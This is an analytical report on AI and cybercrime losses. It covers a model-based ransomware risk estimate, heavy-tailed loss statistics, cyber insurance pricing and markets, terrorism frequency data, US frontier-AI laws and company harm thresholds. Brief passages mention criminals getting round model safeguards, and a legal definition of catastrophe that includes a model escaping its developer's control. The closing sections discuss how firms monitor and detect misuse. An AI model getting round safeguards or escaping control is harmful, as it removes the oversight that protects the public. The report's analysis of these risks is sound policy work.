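Estimated harm from ransomware against large companies was lower with the best AI of 2025 than without AI, but this finding is weak because of how the language model handled uncertainty. The researchers attribute the lower estimate partly to the model's prediction that AI tools would hinder attackers, particularly in the size of ransoms. The model also tended to give a narrower range than the estimate without AI, with less room for very high values, which lowers the average even if the most likely value is the same.

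The second, purely statistical reason is that trimming the highest values is a poor way to find out whether AI makes very large losses more common.

Its estimates of attack numbers are doubtful too. In the one scenario where human experts and the language model answered the same questions, their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the language model's. If the same bias affects the other scenarios, AI's effect on the number of attacks is larger than the published figures.

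The human answers are not a firm standard either. They came from only nine volunteers, whose estimates of quantities varied widely. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every exercise, regardless of difficulty. No existing data can show which experts were right about how success on an exercise translates into crime.

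Estimates of the total are very uncertain. With the best AI of 2025, the language model's estimate of yearly harm from ransomware against small firms ranges from $9 million to $1.7 billion. Murray and his co-authors advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and consider comparisons between scenarios more useful.

AI has also improved since they wrote. Their "best AI" solved about half of the Cybench exercises, while GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest test network in every attempt. The estimates for stronger AI are probably the better guide to late 2026, at least for criminals who can get round the safeguards on such models. The calculation may overstate the harm because it assumes that all criminals can do this and leaves out any improvement in defences.

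The most important gap for extreme losses is in the last part of the equation, damage per attack. The researchers estimated the average damage and their uncertainty about that average, but not how much damage varies between attacks. They acknowledge that damage probably has a heavy tail and suggest modelling it separately. An analyst could take the number of successful attacks from their equation and draw the damage from each one from a capped power law. The exponent and the cap would still have to come from past losses or expert judgement, and attacks that share a cause would need a separate model.

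Near misses could supply some of the missing data. Wheatley and his co-authors recommend a method from nuclear safety, in which engineers study minor failures and estimate how close each came to an accident. A list of accidents would leave out the Fukushima Daini power station, which survived the 2011 tsunami partly because it happened to keep one external power line. It would include the nearby Daiichi station, which lost all of its lines.

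Computer crime has many such cases. One is the leak at MC2 Data, which apparently involved no theft. Another would be an AI agent reaching a bank's payment system but failing the last login check, which a database of losses would not record. If companies had to report these events, analysts could see whether attackers were getting closer to the largest targets before one of them succeeded.

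## What concentrated losses do to insurance

Insurers have to price extreme losses even when there are too few past events to estimate how likely such losses are. An insurer collects a yearly *premium* from each customer and uses the money to pay the few who suffer a loss. This *pooling* works because the total losses across many customers are easier to predict than any one customer's loss.

Suppose each customer has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million, for an average annual loss of $10,000. An insurer with 100 customers expects one claim a year, but it has to be ready for four to be able to pay in 99 years out of 100. It therefore needs reserves of $30,000 per customer on top of a $10,000 premium. An insurer with 10,000 customers expects 100 claims and has to be ready for 124, so it needs reserves of only $2,400 per customer.

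This assumes that the losses are independent. If the correlation between any two customers is 0.01, the standard deviation of the number of claims among the 10,000 rises from 10 to 100, as large as the expected number of claims. Doubling the number of customers would double the expected number of claims and roughly double the standard deviation, so a bigger pool is hardly safer.

Insurers protect themselves with a *policy limit*, the most that a policy will pay. Large companies often buy cover in *layers*. A primary insurer might pay the first $10 million of a loss, and an excess insurer might pay the part between $10 million and $100 million. Insurers also buy their own insurance from *reinsurers*, often for losses above what they can afford. Henderson and colleagues note that insurers pass an unusually high share of cyber risk to reinsurers, and take this as a sign that insurers are uneasy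 about keeping it.

### When pooling makes matters worse

Pooling can fail even for independent losses if the tail is heavy enough. *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* (Ibragimov and Walden, 2007) measures risk by *value at risk*, the loss that an insurer has only a small chance of exceeding, such as one year in 100. The paper shows that if the tail exponent a is below 1 and losses have no upper limit, an insurer that swaps one whole risk for equal shares in several increases its value at risk.

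With a tail this heavy, a disastrous total nearly always comes from one huge loss. If an insurer holds a 1% share in each of 100 risks instead of the whole of one, it takes a loss 100 times as large to ruin it, but any of the 100 risks could produce that loss. If a = 1.5, a loss 100 times as large is 1,000 times rarer, so sharing makes ruin a tenth as likely. If a = 0.74, it is only 30 times rarer, so sharing makes ruin about three times as likely.

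For the distributions Ibragimov and Walden study, the reserve needed for n shared risks is n^(1/a − 1) times the reserve for one whole risk.

| Tail exponent a | Reserve for shares in 100 risks, relative to one whole risk |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.74 | 5.0 |
| 0.64 | 13.3 |

Real losses have a cap, and pooling is worse than holding one risk only if that cap is very high. For a = 0.85 and a one-in-100 reserve, Ibragimov and Walden calculate that holding two risks is certain to be worse than holding one if the largest possible loss is at least about 2,700 times the reserve. For 35 risks, the figure is almost 25,000 times. These bounds are cautious, so pooling may also be worse with a much lower cap. For any given cap, pooling helps again once there are enough risks to share.

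Correlation alone does less harm to insurance. Ibragimov and Walden found in *Value at risk under dependence and heavy-tailedness* that spreading risks is still worthwhile when common shocks affect several of them, as long as the average loss is finite and all the risks are available to share. Ibragimov and Prokhorov (2016) found in *Heavy tails and copulas* that with a tail exponent of 1 or less, spreading doesn't reduce value at risk for a large class of dependent losses either.

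In *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden describe how these results can keep a whole market from covering catastrophes or sharing them through reinsurance, even though the industry has enough capital to do so. Suppose that sharing would make insurers safer if 50 took part, but more exposed if only five did. None would start, because no insurer wants to be among the first five.

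The trap can arise when losses have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability, which means that an insurer's owners don't pay the part of a loss that exceeds its capital. The owners therefore gain little when sharing risk makes the very worst losses smaller, and they are worse off if it makes bankruptcy more frequent.

Policy limits make such losses easier to insure by capping each claim. If losses start at $1 million and follow a power law with a = 0.74, a policy that pays the first $10 million of each loss has an expected claim of $4.15 million. Over 100 independent events, the average claim would typically be within 8% of that amount. The insurer can easily pool these claims, but the customer bears any loss above the limit.

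### What a heavier tail costs each layer

The same power law can be used to price every layer. With amounts in millions of dollars, the expected loss per event in the layer from L to U is

(U^(1 − a) − L^(1 − a)) / (1 − a)

The lowest layer also includes the first $1 million of each event's losses, since every event costs at least that much. The table compares a = 0.74 with a = 0.64, which gives a heavier tail.

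| Part of the loss | Expected loss per event, a = 0.74 | Expected loss per event, a = 0.64 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | $4.15 million | $4.59 million | up 10% |
| $10 million to $100 million | $5.7 million | $8.2 million | up 43% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $10.4 million | $18.8 million | up 80% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $19.0 million | $43.1 million | up 127% |

If a group of customers suffers one such event a year on average, these amounts are also each layer's break-even premiums, before expenses and profit. To break even under the heavier tail, a primary insurer that covers the first $10 million would have to raise its price by 10%, while a reinsurer that covers the layer from $100 million to $1 billion would have to charge 80% more.

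Doubling the number of attacks, with the same mix of sizes, would double the expected loss in every layer. That would hurt a primary insurer far more than the heavier tail would, but the heavier tail would be worse for the highest layer in the table. If the extra attacks could only be small, they would affect only the lowest layer.

The reinsurer would also take much longer than the primary insurer to notice the change. With one event a year, the primary insurer pays a claim every year. The reinsurer, which covers losses above $100 million, pays about once in 30 years when a = 0.74 and once in 19 years when a = 0.64. It could charge the old price for decades without learning from its own claims that the price was too low.

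Victims bear uninsured losses, which often include the largest ones. *The market for catastrophe risk*, a study of insurance against hazards such as hurricanes and earthquakes, found that most insurers bought relatively little reinsurance against the largest events, where theory suggests it is most valuable. The price of reinsurance was high compared with the expected loss, and the study's preferred explanation is a restricted supply of capital. That capital would become scarcer if more of the harm from crime came from a few very large attacks.

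### The market in 2026

Insurers worldwide collected more than $16 billion in cyber insurance premiums in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026). *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper from two international bodies that work with financial supervisors, cites an estimate that insurance covers only about 1% of the world's losses from cyber incidents, along with estimates of those losses ranging from $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year. If insurers pay out roughly half of their premiums, claims come to about $8 billion, so the 1% figure fits only the lowest estimates of total losses, and the insured share may be smaller.

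American state regulators publish the most detailed figures through their national association, the NAIC. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that US cyber insurance premiums rose 3.5% to $9.46 billion in 2025. Other estimates of growth range from almost zero, in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026), to nearly 11%, in Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026). The low estimate comes from the rating agency AM Best, which attributes the apparent growth to one insurer moving business from an offshore company to an American one.

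Claims rose 20% but policies rose 33%, so claims per policy fell by about a tenth. That fall is hard to interpret because most policies are small additions to other business insurance (Hemenway, 2026, *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements*). These additions grew fastest but bring in only about 4% of premiums.

The *loss ratio*, the share of premiums that pays for losses, rose from 48.7% to 53%. An 8% price cut would have caused the same rise with no change in losses, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that attacks got worse.

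The loss ratio is more informative when split by layer. It rose by about 8 percentage points to 57% for primary policies but fell slightly to 52% for excess policies. A heavier tail should hurt excess insurers most. One year is weak evidence, though, because excess claims are rare and large losses take time to settle.

Claims at the insurer Chubb, which the NAIC report cites, fit a shift towards large losses better. Among companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, the average claim doubled from $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025, while the number of claims fell from 15 to 10 per 100 policies. The expected cost per policy therefore rose by a third, from $330,000 to $440,000. Among small and midsize companies, the average claim fell from about $215,000 to $142,000. Currat and colleagues attribute the rise at large companies partly to privacy lawsuits and business interruption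 costs, so it may not mean that criminals have become more ambitious.

Prices kept falling despite the higher loss ratio. AM Best counted eight straight quarters of price cuts up to the first quarter of 2026. Its analyst Christopher Graham told Reinsurance News that insurers had raised prices immediately during the pandemic's ransomware surge, but that this time the cuts were accelerating. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported that by September customers were finding it harder to get cuts. In December, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that the rating agency S&P thought American prices might rise in the second half of 2027.

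Cheap insurance is weak evidence that the danger is small. Competition for customers sets the price from year to year, and an insurer that charges too little to cover a rare catastrophe still profits in every year without one.

Insurers can also pass extreme losses to investors through *catastrophe bonds*. Investors put up money, earn interest on it and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. Hinton reports that insurers sold more than $1.3 billion of these bonds for cyber catastrophes in 2025. That would cover less than 1% of a $200 billion loss, although insurers would owe only the insured part.

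### What insurers expect from AI

Insurers who have commented on AI mostly expect more attacks. Shelley Ma of the insurer Coalition, quoted in MSSP Alert's *Ransom Demands are Up, but Payouts are Down, Coalition Finds*, said that gangs attack both rich organisations and as many smaller companies as they can, and that AI increases the number and speed of attacks. Stephanie Hewerdine, who directs claims at the cyber insurer Cowbell, told Insurance Journal that she expected criminals to automate more attacks with AI and more small gangs to appear. In the pricing example, both views correspond to a rise in volume, which would affect primary insurers first.

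Regulators worry more about losses that happen at the same time. According to the NAIC report, three companies provide over 60% of the world's cloud computing, and each had a serious outage in 2025. The report also describes an AI system that found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. When the discovery became public, 99% of the flaws had no fix. The NAIC thinks prices don't yet reflect these threats. Currat and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such AI systems.

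### What policies leave out

Many policies exclude the events that could cause the largest losses. Currat and colleagues report that policies commonly exclude war, terrorism and hostile acts by states. Policies also often exclude failures of shared infrastructure such as electricity grids and undersea cables. When a supplier's systems fail, a policy may pay only if it names that supplier or that type of supplier.

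State-backed hackers carry out many of the largest thefts, so the exclusion for hostile acts can affect theft claims too. An insurer could refuse a claim by arguing that a foreign government was behind the attack, and the victim would then have to dispute evidence that intelligence agencies may keep secret. Some insurers sell separate cover for computer attacks in war.

Standard cyber policies also often exclude or sharply limit coverage for fraud in which a criminal tricks an employee into sending money, so companies may need a separate crime policy. If AI mainly increased this kind of fraud, claims on cyber policies would include only part of the losses.

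Rosanes reports that AI has raised unresolved questions about insurance cover. Insurers faced a similar problem with *silent cyber*, their term for property or liability policies that neither include nor exclude computer attacks. After past attacks, companies made most of their claims under property policies that insurers had never priced to cover them. Insurers have since added explicit exclusions to many of these policies.

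An exclusion for AI-enabled attacks would be hard to apply, because a victim usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the phishing email that let the attacker in. It would also be unclear whether the exclusion covered the Binance theft, in which the hackers used the company's own AI tool. Insurers that wanted to avoid extreme losses could instead limit what they pay for any event that hits many customers at once, whatever its cause.

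### Are extreme losses insurable?

Henderson and colleagues argue that extreme cyber losses are no worse than the natural disasters insurers already cover, because they expect a $200 billion event only about once in 200 years. They also cite Eling, Elvedi and Falco, who calculated losses of $0.7 billion to $35 billion for six extreme attack scenarios. In earlier scenarios, other researchers had estimated much larger losses, from 0.2% to 2% of GDP. Henderson and colleagues attribute this wide range partly to the lack of a common method.

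One objection is that past claims can't bound future losses. Currat and colleagues note that the usual insurance models assume a stable distribution of losses, while attackers and technology keep changing. Insurers therefore also rely on scenarios, and they buy their catastrophe models from a few suppliers. If those models share a mistake, many insurers will underprice the same event.

Analysts can reach opposite conclusions about whether cyber risk is insurable, even from the same past losses. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) estimated tail exponents from Advisen's loss data by several methods, some of which gave less weight to the most extreme and least reliable figures. Depending on the method, premiums ranged from affordable to so high that the risk was effectively uninsurable.

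The pricing example shows why the choice matters so much for the upper layers. Suppose the best estimate of a is 0.74, but the true value could be 0.1 higher or lower. The break-even premium is then between $3.8 million and $4.6 million for the first $10 million, and between $5.8 million and $18.8 million for the layer from $100 million to $1 billion. A reinsurer covering that upper layer could therefore charge about a third of what it needs to break even.

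Natural disasters are also limited to a region. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that a hurricane in southern Florida hardly affects California, and that a computer attack may not be contained in this way. An insurer can balance houses in Florida against houses in California, but companies in both states may run the same software, so one attack could hit both.

Neither side's evidence rules out the other's view. Insurers may well be able to survive a $200 billion event, especially if their policies exclude most of it, but that doesn't mean they can reliably price cover for it. Ordinary losses up to a limit look insurable on almost any estimate of extreme losses, while whether the largest common-cause events are insurable depends on guesses about attacks that have never happened.

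Currat and colleagues suggest that some of these events, such as state-sponsored attacks, may need public-private pools, in which governments share the cost with insurers. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden give a different reason for public involvement. In their model, the industry already has enough capital, and a central agency may only need to coordinate the sharing. If they are right about cyber insurance, a government could help without taking on much of the loss itself.

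A government that promised to pay for the largest losses would take on the part of the risk most sensitive to the tail. In the example, its expected cost for the layer from $1 billion to $10 billion would more than double if a fell from 0.74 to 0.64. The promise could also give companies and insurers less reason to reduce their dependence on a single supplier, unless the government required better security in return.

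### Security requirements and the choice of victim

Currat and colleagues report that after ransomware losses rose sharply, many insurers began requiring customers to have a second login check, software that detects intruders on each computer, and networks divided into separate parts. Insurers also raised prices and set lower coverage limits for ransomware.

These requirements may push criminals towards victims without insurance. Among Coalition policyholders who faced a ransom demand, the share who paid fell from 44% in 2024 to 14% in 2025. Suppose a gang breaks into 5% of the uninsured firms it tries, and 30% of those pay. It breaks into 2% of the insured firms it tries, and 14% of those pay. For every 100 attempts on each group, it collects 1.5 ransoms from uninsured firms and 0.28 from insured ones. Ransoms from insured firms would have to be more than five times as large for the gang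 to make more money by attacking them.

Large companies buy most cyber insurance, and only an estimated 10% to 20% of small and midsize businesses have any. Insurers' security requirements therefore tend to protect larger companies and leave smaller ones exposed, which would make attacks on small firms more common. Some criminals would still target large companies, because many can pay far more than five times as much as a small firm. An intruder who finds a company's insurance policy in the stolen files also learns how much the insurer might contribute to a ransom.

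Claims can't show how many criminals have moved to other targets, because uninsured victims don't file any. The fall in claims from Chubb's largest customers could mean that criminals made fewer successful attacks, or that they robbed other insurers' customers or uninsured companies instead.

Requirements that reduce ordinary losses can also create a shared weakness. Software that detects intruders needs deep access to every computer it protects, and a few suppliers serve many of the companies that insurers cover. One of them, CrowdStrike, caused the 2024 outage with a faulty update. *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* reports AM Best's warning that selling cover to many more small firms could also expose insurers to more losses at once. Insurers could reduce the danger by accepting several competing security products and tracking how many customers use each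 one.

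## From profitable crime to catastrophe

Nearly all the evidence on whether AI favours large attacks comes from criminals who want money. People who fear an AI-enabled catastrophe usually have a different attacker in mind, who wants to do as much harm as possible. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI raises the most harm that one person or a small group can do.
2. Some people want to do as much harm as they can.
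3. So the largest attacks will become larger.

Crime for profit provides good evidence for the first premise when the harm happens over computer networks. One criminal used an AI agent to extort at least 17 organisations in a month. Such cases provide much weaker evidence about attacks that also need materials and physical work. They provide almost none about the second premise, because few people in the records wanted destruction for its own sake.

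*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of attackers separately from their chance of success. AI could make success far more likely without changing how many people want to attack.

### Small ransoms, large losses

The profit motive should keep attacks smaller than they would be if the attacker wanted destruction, but it limits only the attacker's gain. A thief can take no more than the victim has, and an extortionist can get no more than the victim will pay. An extortionist also needs the victim to stay in business and believe that paying will help. An attacker who wants destruction has none of these constraints. In two well-known cases, attacks made for profit caused losses far greater than the attacker's gain.

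In February 2024 a ransomware gang attacked Change Healthcare, the American processor of medical payments. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its owner, UnitedHealth, told the US Senate that the company had paid a ransom of $22 million. Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack* puts UnitedHealth's cost for 2024 at $3.09 billion, including $2.2 billion for the direct response and $867 million for disrupted business. That is about 140 times the ransom and nearly twice the figure in Johansmeyer's catalogue. Neither figure includes losses at clinics and hospitals. UnitedHealth lent them $9.03 billion, and they had repaid $4.5 billion by its year-end report.

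UnitedHealth could have paid far more. It made $14.4 billion in profit that year, according to CBS News, so the ransom equaled about 13 hours of profit.

The ransom that Colonial Pipeline paid in 2021, about $4.4 million, was also small compared with the disruption. The pipeline normally carried about 2.5 million barrels of fuel a day, so the shutdown of about five days delayed some 525 million gallons. If the delay cost fuel users just one cent per gallon, they lost about $5.3 million, more than the ransom. The Justice Department later seized most of the ransom, leaving the criminals with 11.3 bitcoin, worth about $660,000 when Colonial paid.

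The gang, DarkSide, probably never meant to stop the flow of fuel. Its malware hit Colonial's business computers, and the company itself shut down the pipeline as a precaution. DarkSide then announced that it wanted to make money, not cause problems for society. Within a week it said it was closing down. Gangs that want money have good reason to avoid this much attention.

Criminals who want only a few million dollars can therefore accidentally cause billions in losses if they attack a company that many others depend on. If AI leads them to attack more such companies, the largest losses will grow even if nobody becomes more intent on destruction. The profit motive still limits some harm, since a gang that sells a decryption key wants the victim's systems to work again. The Russian officers who released NotPetya had no such interest and gave their victims no way to recover.

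Attackers who want destruction are at a disadvantage because their attacks earn no money. A gang can fund its next attack with its last ransom, but these attackers need money from elsewhere. Cheap AI may therefore matter more to them. In the earlier example, an expert's attempt on a company cost $8,000 and an AI system's attempt cost $168. A group with $10,000 could afford one attempt by an expert, or 59 by AI if it could get a capable model without safeguards.

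### How few people want mass harm

Suppose that one person in a million wants to kill as many people as possible, and one in a thousand has the skill to do it. Of the world's eight billion people, 8,000 would have the wish and, if wish and skill are unrelated, eight would have both. If AI gave the skill to one person in ten, that eight would become 800. These numbers are invented and ignore materials, money and the police, but they illustrate why a change that hardly shows in crime statistics could greatly affect the risk of catastrophe. Thieves are common, so better tools make an existing problem somewhat worse, whereas people who want mass harm are so rare that a lack of skill may have stopped nearly all of them.

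Terrorism records are the best evidence on people who attack for reasons other than money. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) used a database of 28,445 attacks between 1968 and June 2006. About 62% had no recorded deaths or injuries, and only 547 killed 12 people or more. Mass killing is therefore unusual even among terrorists, whether because most don't want it or because they fail.

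Above 12 deaths, the number killed per attack follows a power law with a tail exponent a of 1.38. An attack ten times as deadly is therefore about 24 times rarer. In the insurance claims that Henderson and colleagues studied, a common-cause event ten times as large was only 5.5 times rarer, so the very largest events dominate terrorism less. The deadliest attack in the database, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people, about 7% of all the deaths recorded. (The database counts each target separately, so that day's attacks appear as three events. Counted by common cause, they would be one.)

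Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the New York attack, which was more than five times as deadly as the next largest, was an outlier. They removed it from a later version of the data, with 13,274 deadly attacks up to 2007, and drew 10,000 random samples from the rest. They fitted a power law above 10 deaths to each sample and calculated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one they had removed. On average, the fits imply that about one deadly attack in 37,000 would be that large, which gives a chance of about 30% that at least one would occur among 13,274 attacks.

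They repeated this with two distributions whose tails eventually fall faster, and made forecasts for 2012 to 2021.

| | 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, at 400 deadly attacks a year | At 2,000 a year | At 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The forecast depends more on the number of attacks than on the choice of distribution. That number rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least 10 people showed no trend and averaged about 8%. The data thefts that Maillart and Sornette studied also changed in frequency but not in their mix of sizes.

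AI could raise the risk by making attacks more frequent or by making a larger share of them very deadly. Five times as many attacks would raise the power-law forecast from 12% to 46%. If the number of attacks stayed the same but the exponent a fell from 1.4 to 1.2, attacks as deadly as the one in New York would become about three times as common.

No attack from 2012 to 2021 killed that many people in one place on one day. This hardly tests the forecasts, because they gave that result a 54% to 81% chance, assuming 2,000 attacks a year.

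### Objections to extrapolating from past attacks

The journal that published the estimate invited other statisticians to discuss it. In *Editorial*, Paddock (2013) reports that they questioned how to model such rare events, and whether attacks are independent and come from a single distribution. One contribution, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), objects to predicting rare events from history alone.

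Some evidence supports the doubt about a single distribution. Clauset (2009) reports in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* that the power law still holds within types of weapon and levels of economic development, but not within regions or tactics. The worldwide curve may therefore combine several different distributions, and its shape could change if one of them came to account for a larger share of attacks.

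The choice of distribution is also less certain than it first seemed. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch rejected the lognormal in 2007. But the data in the 2013 paper, which looked only at attacks with at least 10 deaths, were not enough to distinguish a lognormal from a power law. Under the lognormal, the estimated chance of a very large attack is only about a third as high.

The most serious problem with applying this method to AI is that it assumes a stable world. Clauset and Woodard accept that technology and politics change, and that their data exclude prevented attacks. Chemical and biological attacks, which are central to many fears about AI, have been rare at every size, so the record is weak evidence of how deadly they could become. The record does support the second premise, since some people clearly have tried to kill thousands, but it isn't evidence of how much AI would help the next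 people who try.

### Where laws and companies draw the line

Three American states have passed laws about catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. California acted first, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

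- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has a virtually identical one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois goes further by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

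AI companies have set their own thresholds for harm, which differ enormously. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with such laws, uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its own safety policy, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number and refers to existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a paper from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists a Meta threshold for widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.

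The next table applies these definitions to a single theft of $5 billion and to 1,000 unrelated attacks that cost $5 million each. The single theft is somewhat smaller than the $6.3 billion that hackers took from Binance in October 2026.

| | One theft of $5 billion | 1,000 attacks of $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | only if the AI acted without meaningful human oversight | no |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | large enough | no |
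| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | no | no |
| Anthropic | probably not | probably not |
| Meta's fraud threshold | only if it was part of widespread fraud | yes, if they were fraud |

The condition about human oversight excludes many crimes. If thieves spent months directing an AI system towards an exchange's wallets, the theft would fall outside the state definition however much they took. It is also unclear whether a court would count most of UnitedHealth's $3.09 billion loss as damage to property, because it came from response costs and disrupted business.

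California's list of definitions doesn't include "incident", so it is again unclear what counts as one attack. A prosecutor could argue that 1,000 robberies through the same flaw were a single $5 billion incident, but would have a much weaker case if each break-in took a different route.

Thresholds based on what a model can do avoid some of this trouble. OpenAI's middle tier for cyberattacks covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, so a model that made the 1,000 small attacks possible could require stronger safeguards even though no single attack was catastrophic. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies haven't yet settled how to weigh the combined help a model gives many novices against the help it gives one attacker attempting something very large.

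Murray and colleagues object that capability is a source of risk and doesn't measure it. They suggest using claims about harm instead, such as 90% confidence that a model would cause more than $1 billion of expected damage a year. Such a limit would count small attacks. If the 1,000 attacks happened every year, they would cost $5 billion a year and exceed the limit. A single $5 billion theft once every ten years would average only $0.5 billion a year and stay under it. Regulators who also care about rare, large losses would need a second limit, on the chance of any event above a given size. American aviation authorities already have one like this, requiring that failures which would bring down an aircraft happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

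### Safeguards for common crimes and rare ones

The two patterns of harm call for different safeguards. Many small attacks leave many traces, so an AI company that flags accounts making more than 1,000 suspicious requests a day will catch a fraudster who makes 50,000. It will miss a user who makes 20 a day for six months, even though that user may be planning something much worse. To find that user, the company has to judge how serious the requests are and review them together over months, which means keeping more private data and paying skilled people to read it.

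Rarity makes the search even harder. Suppose a company has 10 million users, of whom 10,000 commit fraud and one is preparing a catastrophe. It has a separate detector for each kind of misuse, and each detector catches 99% of the guilty and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The fraud detector flags about 20,000 people, half of them fraudsters. The catastrophe detector flags about 10,000 innocent people and, at best, the one guilty person. Investigators who find nothing in the first few thousand cases may well stop looking carefully.

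A company that misses 1% of fraudsters can close their accounts when victims complain, but it may get no second chance with an attacker who wants mass harm. Blocking dangerous help for everyone therefore makes more sense for the worst misuse than waiting for a suspicious pattern. Anthropic does this for chemical and biological weapons with automatic filters, though it exempts trusted users.

Blocking requests is harder to justify in computer security, because a request that helps a criminal find a flaw also helps a defender fix it. Strict filters could leave more flaws unfixed and so make ordinary crime worse. Giving verified defenders access would reduce this risk, though small firms and volunteers who maintain free software may find it hard to qualify.

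Rules that focus on catastrophe can miss the harm from small attacks, which can accumulate without reaching the rules' threshold. OpenAI says its high threshold helps it give the most severe risks enough attention, and that its safeguards also cover lesser harms. Anthropic handles lesser harms under a separate usage policy. But California's requirement that large developers publish how they assess and reduce risks covers only catastrophic ones, so outsiders have less information for judging how well a company prevents fraud.

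### Whether small attacks give warning of large ones

Seismologists learn about large earthquakes from small ones, because both follow the same power law and have the same physical causes. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) similarly argues that researchers can learn some things about very rare terrorist attacks from common ones. There is some evidence for this. Clauset and Woodard got a similar estimate of the risk of an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 when they left out that day's attacks and all later ones. An analyst in 2000 could have worked out that such an attack was fairly likely over a few decades, though not when or where it would happen.

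The comparison with earthquakes works only if the same process produces small and large events. This is plausible for theft and extortion, because a gang that robs medium-sized companies may later try a giant one. Petty fraud is much less likely to give warning of mass murder, since different people commit the two. A person who wants to carry out one enormous attack may also skip smaller ones to avoid getting caught.

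Small crimes can still be a warning of what AI makes possible. Once ordinary criminals use AI for work that used to take a skilled team, people with worse intentions can probably do the same. But the warning may come late if the most dangerous users are also the first to try.

A period without catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe is 5% a year, there is a 60% chance of ten years without one. If AI then doubles the annual chance to 10%, there is still a 35% chance that the next ten years will pass without one.

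Analysts would learn more from smaller incidents if somebody collected them. Under California's law, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The term covers a few events that may be small, such as a model that escapes control and injures one person. A theft by an AI system counts only if it meets the definition of a catastrophe. Developers don't have to report failed attempts or thefts of a few million dollars, so these may never appear in the yearly summaries the state will publish from 2027.
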